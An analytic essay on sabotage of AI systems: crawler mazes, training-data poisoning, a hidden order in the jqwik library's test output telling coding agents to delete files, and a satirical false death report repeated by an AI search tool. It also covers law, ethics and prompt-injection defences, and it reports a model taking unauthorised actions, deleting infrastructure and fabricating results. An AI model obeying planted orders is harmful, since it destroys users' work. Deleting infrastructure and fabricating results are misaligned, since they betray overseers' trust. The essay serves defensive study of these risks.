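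The argument has grown, though sabotage has not necessarily grown at the same rate. The number of usable posts from the polarized communities rose from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026, while the share of toxic posts has stayed fairly stable since 2024.

### Blocking as the usual response of site owners

Site owners block AI crawlers far more often than they are known to trap or poison them. Cloudflare (2025) announced on 1 July that more than a million customers had chosen its one-click option for blocking AI crawlers since September 2024. Zhang and colleagues looked for working mazes and poisoning sites whose addresses people had disclosed on Reddit, and found eight. Many owners presumably keep their traps secret, but there would have to be hundreds of thousands of hidden traps to approach a million.

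Blocking crawlers is easier than running a maze to trap them, and it appeals to people who don't want to damage AI. Cloudflare described its blocking option as a way to stop scraping while customers decide on their AI strategy. Many publishers who welcomed its announcement wanted AI companies to pay for their articles, which gave them good reason not to poison those articles. Neil Vogel, the head of the publisher Dotdash Meredith, said it could now give access only to AI partners "willing to engage in fair arrangements".

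Smaller sites have less bargaining power. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, said in the same announcement that large sites can negotiate licences or pay for technology that blocks crawlers, but most people who publish online can do neither. This may help explain why tarpits appeal to people who run their own small servers. Many of them could still use a service like Cloudflare's, but some prefer not to depend on a large company.

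Refusal is also common among the websites that matter most for training. Zhang and colleagues cite a study that found that over 28 percent of the most important and actively maintained sources in C4, a public training dataset, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024.

Future counts of blocking will be harder to interpret as a sign of protest, because a site may block AI crawlers by default even if its owner has no opinion about AI. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has asked the owner of every new site whether to allow AI crawlers. A year later it introduced separate controls for search, agents and training. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Arms Website Owners in Fight Against AI Crawlers* reports that Cloudflare planned new default settings for 15 September 2026, which would allow search but block training and agents on some pages.

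### Surveys of sabotage at work

Some surveys suggesting that sabotage is common among office workers define it too loosely to support that conclusion. Writer (2026), a company that sells AI agents to businesses, announced in April that 29 percent of employees, and 44 percent of Gen Z employees, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Its examples of sabotage were entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools, and refusing to use AI.

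Someone who pastes a confidential document into an unapproved chatbot may be breaking company rules, but that isn't opposition to AI. Refusing to use AI is a boycott, which does not make the system worse. People who refuse to use AI at all were also unlikely to be in the sample, because the survey accepted only employees who already used generative AI at work.

Angelo's article mentions employees who came closer to sabotage by tampering with performance reviews or deliberately producing little work to make AI look less effective. An earlier Writer survey gives a rough idea of how common this is. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* reports that 31 percent of employees admitted to something that could count as sabotage, but only around one in ten had deliberately lowered the quality of their work, tampered with performance metrics or refused to use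 AI. Since that figure includes refusal, the share who had tried to make AI perform or look worse may be smaller.

Thirty percent of the self-declared saboteurs of all ages, or about 9 percent of the employees surveyed, said they acted out of fear of losing their jobs. The headline of Angelo's article attributes the sabotage as a whole to that fear among young workers. Other reasons were security risks (28 percent), a loss of creativity or value at work (26 percent) and the company's poor AI strategy (26 percent). Workers who cited security risks may want a better tool.

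Writer has a commercial interest in these results. Its announcement that 76 percent of executives consider employee sabotage a serious threat also promotes a Writer product offering "full IT supervision and control". Half of the 2,400 people surveyed were senior executives, so the figures for employees come from 1,200 people. The company's two descriptions of the survey also differ on where respondents lived. Writer's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026) includes Australia, while the announcement omits it and adds Ireland and the Benelux countries.

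### How small a group can change a model

Even a small number of participants could matter if they acted together. In algorithmic collective action, people coordinate changes to their own data to influence a company's model. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* that, under certain conditions, changing a tiny fraction of the data can be enough to do this.

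They imagine a group that controls a share *α* of the training data. Every member adds the same signal, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and attaches the same label, such as "software developer". The group succeeds if the trained model gives that label to new résumés containing the signal. For a company that learns perfectly from its data, they derive this guarantee:

success rate ≥ 1 − *Δ* × *ξ* × (1 − *α*) ÷ *α*

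Here *ξ* is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal, and *Δ*, which is at most 1, measures how strongly that data favours a different label. Suppose *Δ* is 1. If the signal appears in one in 100,000 ordinary résumés, a group with 0.1 percent of the data is guaranteed a success rate of at least 99 percent. If it appears in one in 100, the group needs about 9 percent of the data for the formula to guarantee 90 percent success. The group has to outweigh only the data that contains the same signal, as with the rare trigger of a backdoor.

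Hardt and colleagues tested whether a small group could control a model's answers by altering some of its training data. They used nearly 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform and trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict IT skills. The group inserted an unusual small dash after every twentieth word of its résumés and changed their labels. This worked reliably with fewer than 125 résumés, well under 0.5 percent of the training data.

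Members who could change the text but not the label had to alter far more résumés, about 10 percent of those that already had the desired label, or between 1 and 5 percent of the whole dataset. Even then, they could get the label into the model's list of skills but could not reliably make it the top prediction.

The result assumes that members can agree on a rare signal and that the company trains on their data without filtering it out. It also assumes a well-trained model, and in the experiments the group had less success when training stopped early. Hardt and colleagues corrected their analysis of imperfect learners in August 2024, but the correction does not affect the formula above, which is for a perfect learner.

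Most AI sabotage meets few of these conditions, since neither Poison Fountain's output nor maze text carries a shared signal. Many saboteurs also want a worse model, whereas the freelancers in the experiment want one specific response. Hardt and colleagues show that, for a simple class of models, it takes a larger group to steer a company towards a model that performs badly on everyone else's data than towards one that performs well on it. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect that a handful of documents could ruin a chatbot.

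Later work examines what happens when coordination is poor. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that a group with 0.25 percent of the data, of which 10 percent is noise, can do better than one with 0.5 percent of the data, of which 40 percent is noise. Separate groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) finds that some combinations of strategies have unintended effects. AI saboteurs fit well with the pattern that Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, in which real campaigns have usually been split into groups of different sizes with different strategies.

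A group also has to persuade people to join. Hardt and colleagues adapt an old economic argument, in which people who stay out still enjoy part of what the group achieves. Joining is worthwhile only if:

success > cost of joining ÷ (1 − share of the benefit that outsiders get)

If the downside of joining is 0.05, on a scale where complete success is worth 1, and outsiders get 90 percent of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only if the group is already more than half successful. If outsiders get the whole benefit, joining is never worthwhile.

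Private benefits help explain why some tactics attract more people than others. Artists who use Glaze hope to protect their own style, and site owners who use mazes hope to protect their own servers. Poison Fountain offers no such benefit, because if it did make AI worse, every opponent of AI would gain equally. Its participants need another reason, such as conviction or anger. Members of r/poisonai can enjoy the joke whether or not an AI model ever repeats it.

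## Whether the sabotage is justified and lawful

Many saboteurs believe they are responding to a wrong committed by AI companies. Whether that justifies the sabotage depends on what else they could have done and who gets hurt. Its legality depends mainly on intent, damage and permission, and no court appears to have ruled on any of the tactics described here.

### The case for sabotage

AI companies collected much of their training data without asking the people who made it, and those people have few ways to object afterwards. OpenAI lets artists request the removal of their images, but Yacura (2024), in *Self-Defense for Artists in the Age of AI*, notes that this covers only "future" datasets. Courts are also slow. Artists sued Stability AI in January 2023, and Mindgard's *Nightshade Data Poisoning* reports that in August 2024 a judge let copyright claims against Stability AI and three other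 companies go ahead. The ruling came 19 months into the dispute and didn't decide who was right.

Anti-hacking law does little to help website owners. Terms.Law's *Can AI Companies Legally Scrape Your Website?* (2025) describes hiQ v. LinkedIn, in which a US appeals court twice sided with a company that had copied public profiles without bypassing a login. A crawler that ignores robots.txt on an open website is therefore probably not hacking. The owner may still have a claim for copyright infringement or breach of contract, as Ropes & Gray's *Web Scraping in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, but few bloggers can afford to sue an AI company.

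Three researchers at Monash University argue that data poisoning may be justified civil disobedience. Their article for The Conversation, republished by Stuff as *In the face of rampant AI* (2026), starts from the idea that people may break the law when it permits practices that cause serious injustice. Poisoning could meet that test if governments let AI companies operate in ways that damage people's privacy, copyright, work or safety. The researchers compare it to older sabotage by workers, such as farm hands who broke machinery and hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls.

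Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum had made a related argument about surveillance. They recommend obfuscation, which they define as adding "ambiguous, confusing, or misleading information" to interfere with data collection (quoted in Slate's *An Interview With Obfuscation Co-Author Finn Brunton About Online Privacy*, 2015). One example is software that sends Google fake searches to hide a person's real interests. Their *The Fantasy of Opting Out* describes how cameras and a woman's own phone record her movements all morning. She could avoid this only by giving up most of ordinary life, much as a writer can avoid crawlers only by giving up most readers.

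Brunton and Nissenbaum also draw on the political scientist James C. Scott, who studied how Malaysian peasants resisted more powerful people through many small acts of defiance. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, a review of their book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, accepts that obfuscation suits people with little power, but argues that they overstate the need for it and understate its downsides.

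The argument from obfuscation supports some tactics much better than others. Someone who sends fake searches is hiding her interests, and the search engine still works for everyone else. Glaze similarly protects the style of the artist who uses it. Poison Fountain hides nobody's data and is meant to worsen AI for everyone who uses it.

The complaint that companies ignore requests not to be crawled is also only partly true, since the largest companies' declared crawlers mostly obey robots.txt. It is fairer against disguised crawlers, or against companies that collected people's work before those people knew they could object.

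### The comparison with civil disobedience

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* takes the standard account from the philosopher John Rawls. On this account, people who practise civil disobedience break a law openly, without violence and out of conscience, to change laws or policies. They accept the legal consequences to show that they respect the law in general. Protesters are also easier to defend if their target is connected to the wrong they object to. The table applies these conditions to three acts.

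| Condition | A maze for a crawler that ignores robots.txt | A hidden order to delete code | A false report of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | The software is public, but the trap is disguised | Readable in the source code, hidden in a terminal | An obvious joke on Reddit, but not in an AI answer |
| Non-violence | Yes | Yes, though it may destroy someone's work | Yes |
| Acceptance of consequences | Varies, and nobody is known to have faced any | Link used his own name and invited critics to sue | Mostly unclear, since Reddit users rarely give their names |
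| Target connected to the wrong | Yes, the crawler itself | Weakly, through people who use coding agents | Weakly, through a search company and its users |

Openness is the hardest condition for saboteurs to meet, because a developer can remove any page labelled as false. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions a similar objection to Rawls, that protesters who announce their plans give the authorities a chance to stop them. Saboteurs can still be open about who they are and what they want. Poison Fountain's members publish their aims but not their names, so nobody can hold them to account.

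Link used his name, but he hid the message from people watching a terminal. According to Nesbitt, jqwik's user guide presents this as a courtesy that spares human readers a distraction. That is an odd reason to hide it, since those readers owned the files the message told agents to delete.

The Monash researchers mention Rosa Parks, whose refusal to give up her bus seat led to a 13-month boycott. Parks broke the rule she opposed in front of everyone on the bus, and the boycott put pressure on the bus company without deceiving its passengers. Poisoned training data, by contrast, works only if people don't notice it, and the people it misleads may never learn of the protest.

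In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, Rawls also limits his theory to disputes with a legitimate democratic government in a nearly just society. Most saboteurs are in dispute with private companies. The Monash researchers respond that the companies act with state approval, but then a saboteur should want something from the state, such as a law on consent. Poison Fountain's members, however, doubt that regulation alone can work.

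Sabotage that fails these conditions could still be justified. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Rawls point out that violent protest falls outside his definition but may sometimes be right, and one could argue the same about secret protest. If a maze breaks no law, it also falls outside the definition, because it is legal protest.

### Harm to people outside the dispute

Most of these tactics can harm people who had no part in the wrong being protested. The Monash researchers concede that people trust AI too much, so those who receive worse answers may keep relying on them. Poisoning could then add to the harms it is meant to resist. TechRadar also warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage".

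The salt in the sugar bowls raises the same problem, because the hotel's guests drink the salted coffee. But a guest tastes the salt at once and complains to the hotel, while someone who gets a wrong answer about a medicine may not notice the error, and the company may not either.

A saboteur also can't choose who trains on a poisoned page. Common Crawl supplies university researchers and small open projects as well as large companies, which can better afford licensed data and staff to check it. Open datasets have been cheap to attack. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could have poisoned 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60 by buying expired web domains that the dataset still listed. If poisoning makes free data unreliable, companies that can pay for clean data may gain an advantage over everyone else.

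Research that relies on public data could suffer too. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested how poisoned datasets affect AI systems that carry out scientific research. Its authors kept the poisoned data off the public internet and behind a password. They reject real attacks of this kind "under any circumstances" because such attacks could produce large-scale scientific fraud.

Shared software also depends on trust, because programmers accept updates from maintainers they have never met. The jqwik case gave them a reason to hesitate. If they delay updates, they may miss security fixes, including those from maintainers who hide nothing.

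One defense is that AI companies are responsible for the harm, since they collect pages without checking them and encourage people to trust the results. This is a good criticism of the companies, but it doesn't excuse someone who knows that users trust the answers and adds a dangerous error anyway, because the company and the saboteur can both be to blame for the same injury.

Another reply is that sabotage hurts only those who take material without permission. That is true of crawlers that enter a maze robots.txt tells them to avoid. But the robots.txt file on the Nepenthes developer's own site left the maze open, and sabotage can also hurt chatbot users, who didn't choose the training data.

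*Data Leverage* (2020) offers a more practical defence. If a company detects poisoned data and deletes it, the poisoning has the same effect as a data strike, in which people withhold their data. Nobody receives a worse answer, and the company loses material it wanted. This defence suits artists who would be happy for companies to discard their pictures, but not people who disguise errors so that companies won't delete them.

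Some sabotage may be worthwhile even if it has no technical effect. Brown Political Review's *Pick Your Poison* argues that Glaze and Nightshade bring artists together against a common opponent, whatever their technical weaknesses. A lawsuit or a boycott could have the same benefit without misleading anyone.

### How the arguments apply to the three acts

**Wasting a crawler's time** is the easiest act to defend. The crawler's operator has ignored a clear request, can leave at any time, and bears most of the burden. The maze does use electricity, and its text could end up in a public archive. Site owners could make that text less harmful by using true but irrelevant material, as Cloudflare does. This avoids deliberate falsehoods, although a report quoted in *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2025) notes that nobody has shown whether it prevents misinformation.

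**Printing an order to delete code** is the hardest form of sabotage to defend. Link could have made the same objection with a visible request not to use jqwik with agents, without risking the files of programmers who use his library. Wilkowski doubts that taking control of users' applications belongs in the tradition of civil dissent. Version 1.10.1, which contains no order to delete code, is easier to defend.

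**Publishing a false death report.** The rabies story was absurd and easy to correct, and it exposed a weakness in an AI product. But people who saw only the search tool's answer had not agreed to take part in the joke. A believable report about a private person would be much harder to justify, since their family might read it. The false claim that a rabid bite is safe is worse than the false death report, because someone might act on it.

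### American law on damage to computers

The main US anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Some of its offences require unauthorised access to a computer. A website owner who answers a crawler's request never enters the AI company's system, so those offences are unlikely to apply. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court also narrowed the rule on exceeding authorised access, so breaking a company's terms of service is unlikely to violate that rule by itself.

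Another offence, in Title 18, § 1030 of the U.S. Code, covers damage and doesn't require access. A prosecutor would have to prove that:

- the person knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command;
- this damaged a protected computer, a category that includes practically any computer connected to the internet;
- the person intended the damage and had no authorization to cause it.

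Damage here includes anything that corrupts data or software, or makes a system less available. A first offence can bring up to ten years in prison if it causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year or damage to ten or more computers. Otherwise, the maximum is one year. An attempt is also a crime.

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) concludes that poisoning probably violates this rule on its face. The paper considers a customer who sends corrupt input to a service that learns from its users, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. A website owner is in a different position, because the AI company's crawler comes to the site and requests the page.

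An earlier paper, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018), finds it plausible that the CFAA covers poisoning but identifies two unsettled questions: when an innocent input becomes malicious, and when a model counts as damaged. The second would be especially hard to settle for a chatbot that already makes mistakes, because a prosecutor would have to link particular errors to particular pages. Nobody has publicly done this for a commercial model. Intent might be easier to prove, since Poison Fountain has stated that its members want to inflict damage.

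*Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) shows how a court could rule either way under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It imagines teenagers who teach a crowd-sourced credit-scoring model that skateboarders are cautious people. One of them then gets a loan and defaults. The teenagers corrupted the system, but they only used it as its designers had invited the public to. One court refused to apply the Act to a gambler who found a sequence of buttons that made a poker machine pay out, because he had not bypassed any security. In a 2011 case against a labourers' union, however, an appeals court accepted that floods of calls and emails could count as damage if they hindered a company's use of its systems.

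A maze also uses up someone else's resources, but it sends pages only when a crawler requests them, whereas the union sent its messages uninvited. This difference is probably the best legal defence for people who serve false pages on their own sites. Bick (2024), a lawyer, calls poisoning a "legal self-help technique", but no US court appears to have tested the defence. Authorities do not always treat poisoning as an attack. According to Stuff, the Australian Federal Police helped create Silverer, a tool that alters people's own photographs to stop others from using them in deepfakes.

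In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its lawyers to decline to prosecute good-faith security research, as *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) notes. Protesters probably can't rely on this policy, because their aim is to make a system fail rather than to find and fix its weaknesses.

### British law on impairing a computer

UK law is stricter than the CFAA in that the prosecution doesn't have to prove that any damage followed. Under section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, someone commits a crime if they do an act in relation to a computer that they know is unauthorised, and either intend to impair the computer's operation or the reliability of its data or are reckless about whether the act will do so. The maximum sentence is ten years.

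The nearest precedent is *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). A 16-year-old had used a program to send at least half a million emails to the company that had dismissed him. His lawyer argued that a company with an email server consents to receiving email. The High Court held that this consent has limits and compared the company to a householder who accepts letters but doesn't agree to have the letter box "choked with rubbish". One judge suggested asking what the company would have said if the teenager had sought permission first.

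An AI company would presumably refuse permission for a maze. But the letter box comparison works less well here, because a crawler is more like a visitor who comes to the house and takes the rubbish away. Lennon also concerned an older version of section 3, and the court decided only that the defendant had a case to answer.

The Act also punishes, with up to two years in prison, anyone who supplies a program believing that it is likely to be used to commit one of these offences. If a British court decided that serving poisoned pages was illegal, people who write and distribute the tools could be liable as well as the site owners.

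### When an agent obeys planted text

A hidden order to delete files is closer to ordinary computer crime than a maze is. Calo and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an abusive man hides a sound in a television advertisement, and the sound makes his former partner's voice assistant publish her location. A prosecutor could call the sound a command sent to her device. The defence could answer that the man broke no security measure and used voice control, which the device was designed to accept.

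A user who lets a coding agent read test output has not agreed to let a stranger delete files, though Link's defenders can argue that he only printed text and that the agent is supposed to read such output. Because no deletion has been confirmed, a US prosecutor would probably have to charge an attempt. In Britain, the hidden message might be an offence in itself if the court considered it unauthorised and Link knew that it was. A user who had read about the message and installed the library anyway would have a weaker complaint.

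Like most open-source licences, jqwik's disclaims responsibility for faults. The disclaimer may protect a maintainer who makes a mistake, but it can't prevent a criminal prosecution, and many legal systems don't let people contract out of liability for harm they cause on purpose. The CFAA similarly bars lawsuits over negligently designed software, but Link added his message deliberately. Someone who lost only a few tests might still be unable to sue under the CFAA, because a suit based on economic harm alone requires losses of at least $5,000, including the cost of investigating the incident and restoring the files.

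The company that built the agent might share responsibility. The 2018 paper by Siva Kumar and colleagues considers a drone that crashes because someone has tricked its image recognition. Courts have generally not held software makers liable for attacks on their products, and there was no agreed standard for how well a developer should guard against such tricks. A product may also combine parts from several suppliers, which makes it harder to decide who is at fault. The same problems apply to an agent that deletes files because of a sentence in a log.

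Calo and colleagues argue that a company that fails to anticipate such tricks is as irresponsible as one with poor security in general. They suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could treat this failure as an unfair business practice. That would press companies to build agents that resist planted orders, without a court having to decide whether the person who wrote the order was a hacker.

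Computer-misuse law applies least well to the false death report. The people who wrote it posted on Reddit, which allows their group as satire, and DuckDuckGo's software picked up the story on its own. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses the legal risk to researchers who feed AI systems false information, but fraud usually involves trying to gain money or property, which a joke about rabies does not. If someone relied on the story's medical claim and was injured, a court might have to decide whether the people who wrote it, the website that repeated it or the search company was responsible.

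## What the sabotage does to deployed agents and their safety training

The damage from planted text depends on what an agent does after reading it. Some failures have already affected people using AI products, while others have occurred only in researchers' tests.

| Failure | Example | Seen outside tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying a planted order | A coding agent deletes tests because a log tells it to | Not confirmed for a protest message, though agents have installed unknown packages named in companies' own text files |
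| Repeating a falsehood | An AI search tool reports an invented death | Yes, in the DuckDuckGo rabies answer |
| Using an API that doesn't exist | An agent copies an invented function from a poisoned manual | No case traced to sabotage |
| Wasting steps | An agent follows links that lead nowhere | Crawlers do this in mazes, but no agent is known to have done so |
| Stopping when it should go on | An agent breaks off when it reads a certain string | Yes, when Anthropic's test string halted the agent Tom's scheduled tasks |

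Agents also make mistakes like these without sabotage. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, summarises OpenAI's June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a report on tests of the model. According to that summary, GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that users had not authorised more often than its predecessor did, including deleting infrastructure and fabricating results. OpenAI attributed this to the model's greater persistence. A programmer whose tests vanish during an agent's session therefore can't assume that a message in a library was the cause.

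*AgentLSD* (2026) describes a way to separate the two in the laboratory by running the same task with and without a planted trap, checking that the trap was delivered, and recording what the agent does with it. Any consistent change in behaviour must come from the trap. Nobody can rerun a real user's work this way, which probably helps explain why confirmed cases are rare.

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the failures by altering what an agent's tools returned. In one test, five agents judged whether claims were true after retrieving ten passages. When they gave a verdict, the agents were wrong 7.9 percent of the time with no planted passages, 40.2 percent with one and 57.9 percent with five.

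In the other test, the agents followed references through a collection of nearly 10,000 real papers, to which the researchers had added invented papers whose references led in a circle. Three of the five agents entered the circle in at least 74 percent of runs, and most agents wasted about half their steps there. All five used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates are a poor guide to current products.

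Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting falsehoods and resisting mazes are separate skills. Their main figures only weakly support this. Among the models other than Llama 3, which hardly used its tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst on both.

### How a protester differs from a thief

Security engineers plan their defences around a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they control and what they want. In a typical example from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a stranger sends an email with hidden text that makes an agent summarising the inbox forward the user's private messages to the stranger. This attacker is an outsider who wants something valuable and hopes to stay unnoticed, but a protester may be an insider who isn't after anything valuable and doesn't mind being noticed.

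A protester may legitimately own the source that an agent reads, whereas a thief has to get text onto somebody else's page or build a convincing fake. Link maintained jqwik, and Bailey hid his request for cabbages on his own blog, so checking where the text came from would reveal nothing wrong in either case.

A protester also doesn't need to make money. A company can make theft less attractive by keeping passwords and payment cards away from an agent that reads strangers' pages, and investigators can trace a payment to a thief. Neither measure discourages someone who would be satisfied with wasting the company's time.

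Many protesters disclose what they are doing, which helps defenders. Batllet could send Anthropic the exact jqwik message two days after its release because the code was public. But disclosure also encourages imitation, as when other bloggers took up Bailey's idea.

Finally, a protester may be targeting every agent instead of one victim. Someone who picks a victim can find out which agent that person uses and adapt the text to it. A protester's message has to work on whatever agent reads it, and the protester may never learn whether it did. This makes the message less likely to work on any given agent, but a popular library can deliver it to thousands of users at once. If one widely used agent follows it, many people could lose work on the same day.

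Current tests are better at measuring whether attackers can steal from people than whether protesters can disrupt an agent's work. In the main benchmark that Anthropic reports, the attacks are meant to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system or spending money. That includes an order to delete code, but not a message that makes an agent give up or write nonsense. An agent could in principle do very well on such a benchmark by abandoning its task at the first suspicious sentence, which is what some protesters want.

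### How a small risk grows over a long task

Even a message that rarely works can matter to an agent that reads hundreds of pages, files and tool results. As an invented example, take an agent that reads 500 items to write a market report. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 items contains a hostile order, that the agent obeys 2 percent of the hostile orders it reads, and that obeying even one derails the task. Then:

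chance of derailment = 1 − (1 − *p* × *q*)^*n*

Here *p* is the share of items that are hostile, *q* is the chance that the agent obeys a hostile item, and *n* is the number of items it reads. Each item has a 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 chance of derailing the task, so the chance that the agent gets through 500 items without derailment is 0.99998⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.99. That leaves about a 1 percent chance of derailment. If the agent obeyed half of the hostile items, the chance would be about 22 percent.

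The invented share of hostile items is much larger than the one page in 124,000 that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web. At their rate, an agent that obeyed half of the orders would be derailed in about 0.2 percent of such tasks. But a web-wide average can be badly wrong for a particular job. For example, a programmer whose project uses jqwik 1.10.0 gets the message whenever the jqwik tests run.

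The items an agent reads in practice aren't independent, as the formula assumes they are. Meeting one hostile item can make the next more likely to be hostile, and an agent that resists one order can be more likely to resist another. Suppose that the 500 items are 50 pages from each of ten websites, that 1 in 1,000 websites is hostile, and that a hostile site repeats one message on every page. If the agent always reacts to a given message in the same way, it faces ten separate risks instead of 500. An agent that obeys half of the messages is then derailed about 0.5 percent of the time, compared with the 22 percent that the formula gives.

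Repeated attacks on real models aren't independent either. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 percent. Some test cases were probably much harder than others, so extra attempts on them achieved little.

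### From training to a final question

Developers can reduce the danger by lowering *q*, the chance that an agent obeys, or by limiting the damage when it does.

Developers start with the model's training. They show the model many examples in which orders come from the developer or the user, while pages and tool results supply only information, and reward it for keeping the two apart. Models learn this imperfectly, as Ye and colleagues' experiment with tags suggests. Even if a model never followed orders from a web page, a false statement there could still mislead it. Zhan and colleagues describe this as a paradox, because relying on outside sources stops agents from making things up but also exposes them to whoever controls those sources.

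Developers can also train a model on adversarial examples, which are practice tasks that contain a planted attack. The model earns its reward by finishing the user's task without following the attacker's order. This works best with attacks that still succeed, so developers need a steady supply of new ones. Gray Swan, a security company, regularly runs public competitions in which people try to hijack leading models. However, a model may learn what the known attacks look like without learning the general rule. Tests have the same weakness, and Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

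Classifiers are separate checks on what goes into a model or what comes out. Many of Anthropic's products run classifiers called probes, which inspect each tool result and flag text that looks like an injected order. In Claude Code's default mode, another classifier blocks tool calls that seem dangerous. The probe could flag the jqwik message in the test output, and the second classifier could block the deletion.

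A safeguard against misuse by users can also weaken an agent's defenses against attacks by others, as happened with Claude Fable 5.1. Because the model could help people hack, a classifier passes requests that look like hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, 95 percent of the requests that got a valid response went to the older model, and every successful attack was on a request it had answered. Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

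Limited permissions help even when an attack goes undetected. An agent with read-only access to a project can't delete the project's tests, whatever instructions it encounters. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* describes a consumer version called Lockdown Mode, which can restrict or turn off risky features such as web browsing. These limits also make the agent less useful, because without web access it can't look up how a library works.

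The final defence is to ask for confirmation before a step that is hard to undo. This can catch an order that the other defences missed, but only if the person pays attention. Someone who has approved forty harmless deletions may approve the next one without reading it. Training can also make a model more cautious. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. This caution would help against the jqwik message even if the model mistook it for a real order.

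### What the system cards report

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives unusually detailed results. The table shows how often attackers succeeded, first without and then with the probes and other defences against prompt injection.

| Test | Design | Attempts per scenario | Without these defences | With them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models | 1, 10 or 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% or 1.0% | Not tested |
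| Coding | 40 scenarios, with an automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| Coding, stronger attacker | The same 40 scenarios, with longer and more varied training | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Using a computer through its screen | 14 scenarios, with an attacker trained on them | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
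| Browsing | 110 scenarios, with attacks developed against an older Claude model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | No successes |

The results range from 0.1 to 57 percent mainly because the attackers had different advantages. The stronger coding attacker had practised on the same scenarios used in the test. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model and notes that real attackers don't usually know the target system and risk detection with each attempt. A blogger who writes one message and never sees what happens is in an even weaker position. The benchmark and browsing results are closer to that case, although skilled people designed those attacks too. But an attacker who could rehearse against a copy of the agent would probably find an attack that worked.

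In the test with the stronger attacker, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This may overstate its resistance to attacks, because the hacking classifier had already sent the more suspicious requests to Opus 4.8.

A model's score can also change when the test does. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The later card for Fable 5.1 added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 there was 4.8 percent. Scores from different cards therefore shouldn't be compared as if they came from the same test.

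Models are still clearly getting better at resisting injection attacks. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a screen-based system without safeguards succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. Seven months later, only two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in screen-based tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Cheaper models are also improving, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), which covers Claude Haiku 5.5. This matters because companies use such models for quick, repetitive work that can involve a lot of reading. Anthropic presented its newest model,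 Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Progress has not been steady. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reports that outside researchers found the earlier Claude Mythos 5 and its safeguards less effective at blocking injections. The researchers complained that Anthropic had quietly disclosed this and other steps backwards under a reassuring headline.

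OpenAI's test results depend on how the hostile text reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports few failures when an attacker typed the injection into the chat, but more when it came through tools or outside content, which is where an agent would encounter a protest message. NeuralTrust gives GPT-5.6 Sol's robustness scores as 1.000 for connectors, which link the model to other services, and 0.910 for function calls, which let it run a developer's own tools. If these scores are the share of attacks resisted, about 9 percent of the attacks through function calls succeeded.

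OpenAI reports that its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. This result doesn't measure resistance to sabotage, because a user who asks for help with fraud poses a different problem from a web page that tries to take over an honest user's agent. In an update to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

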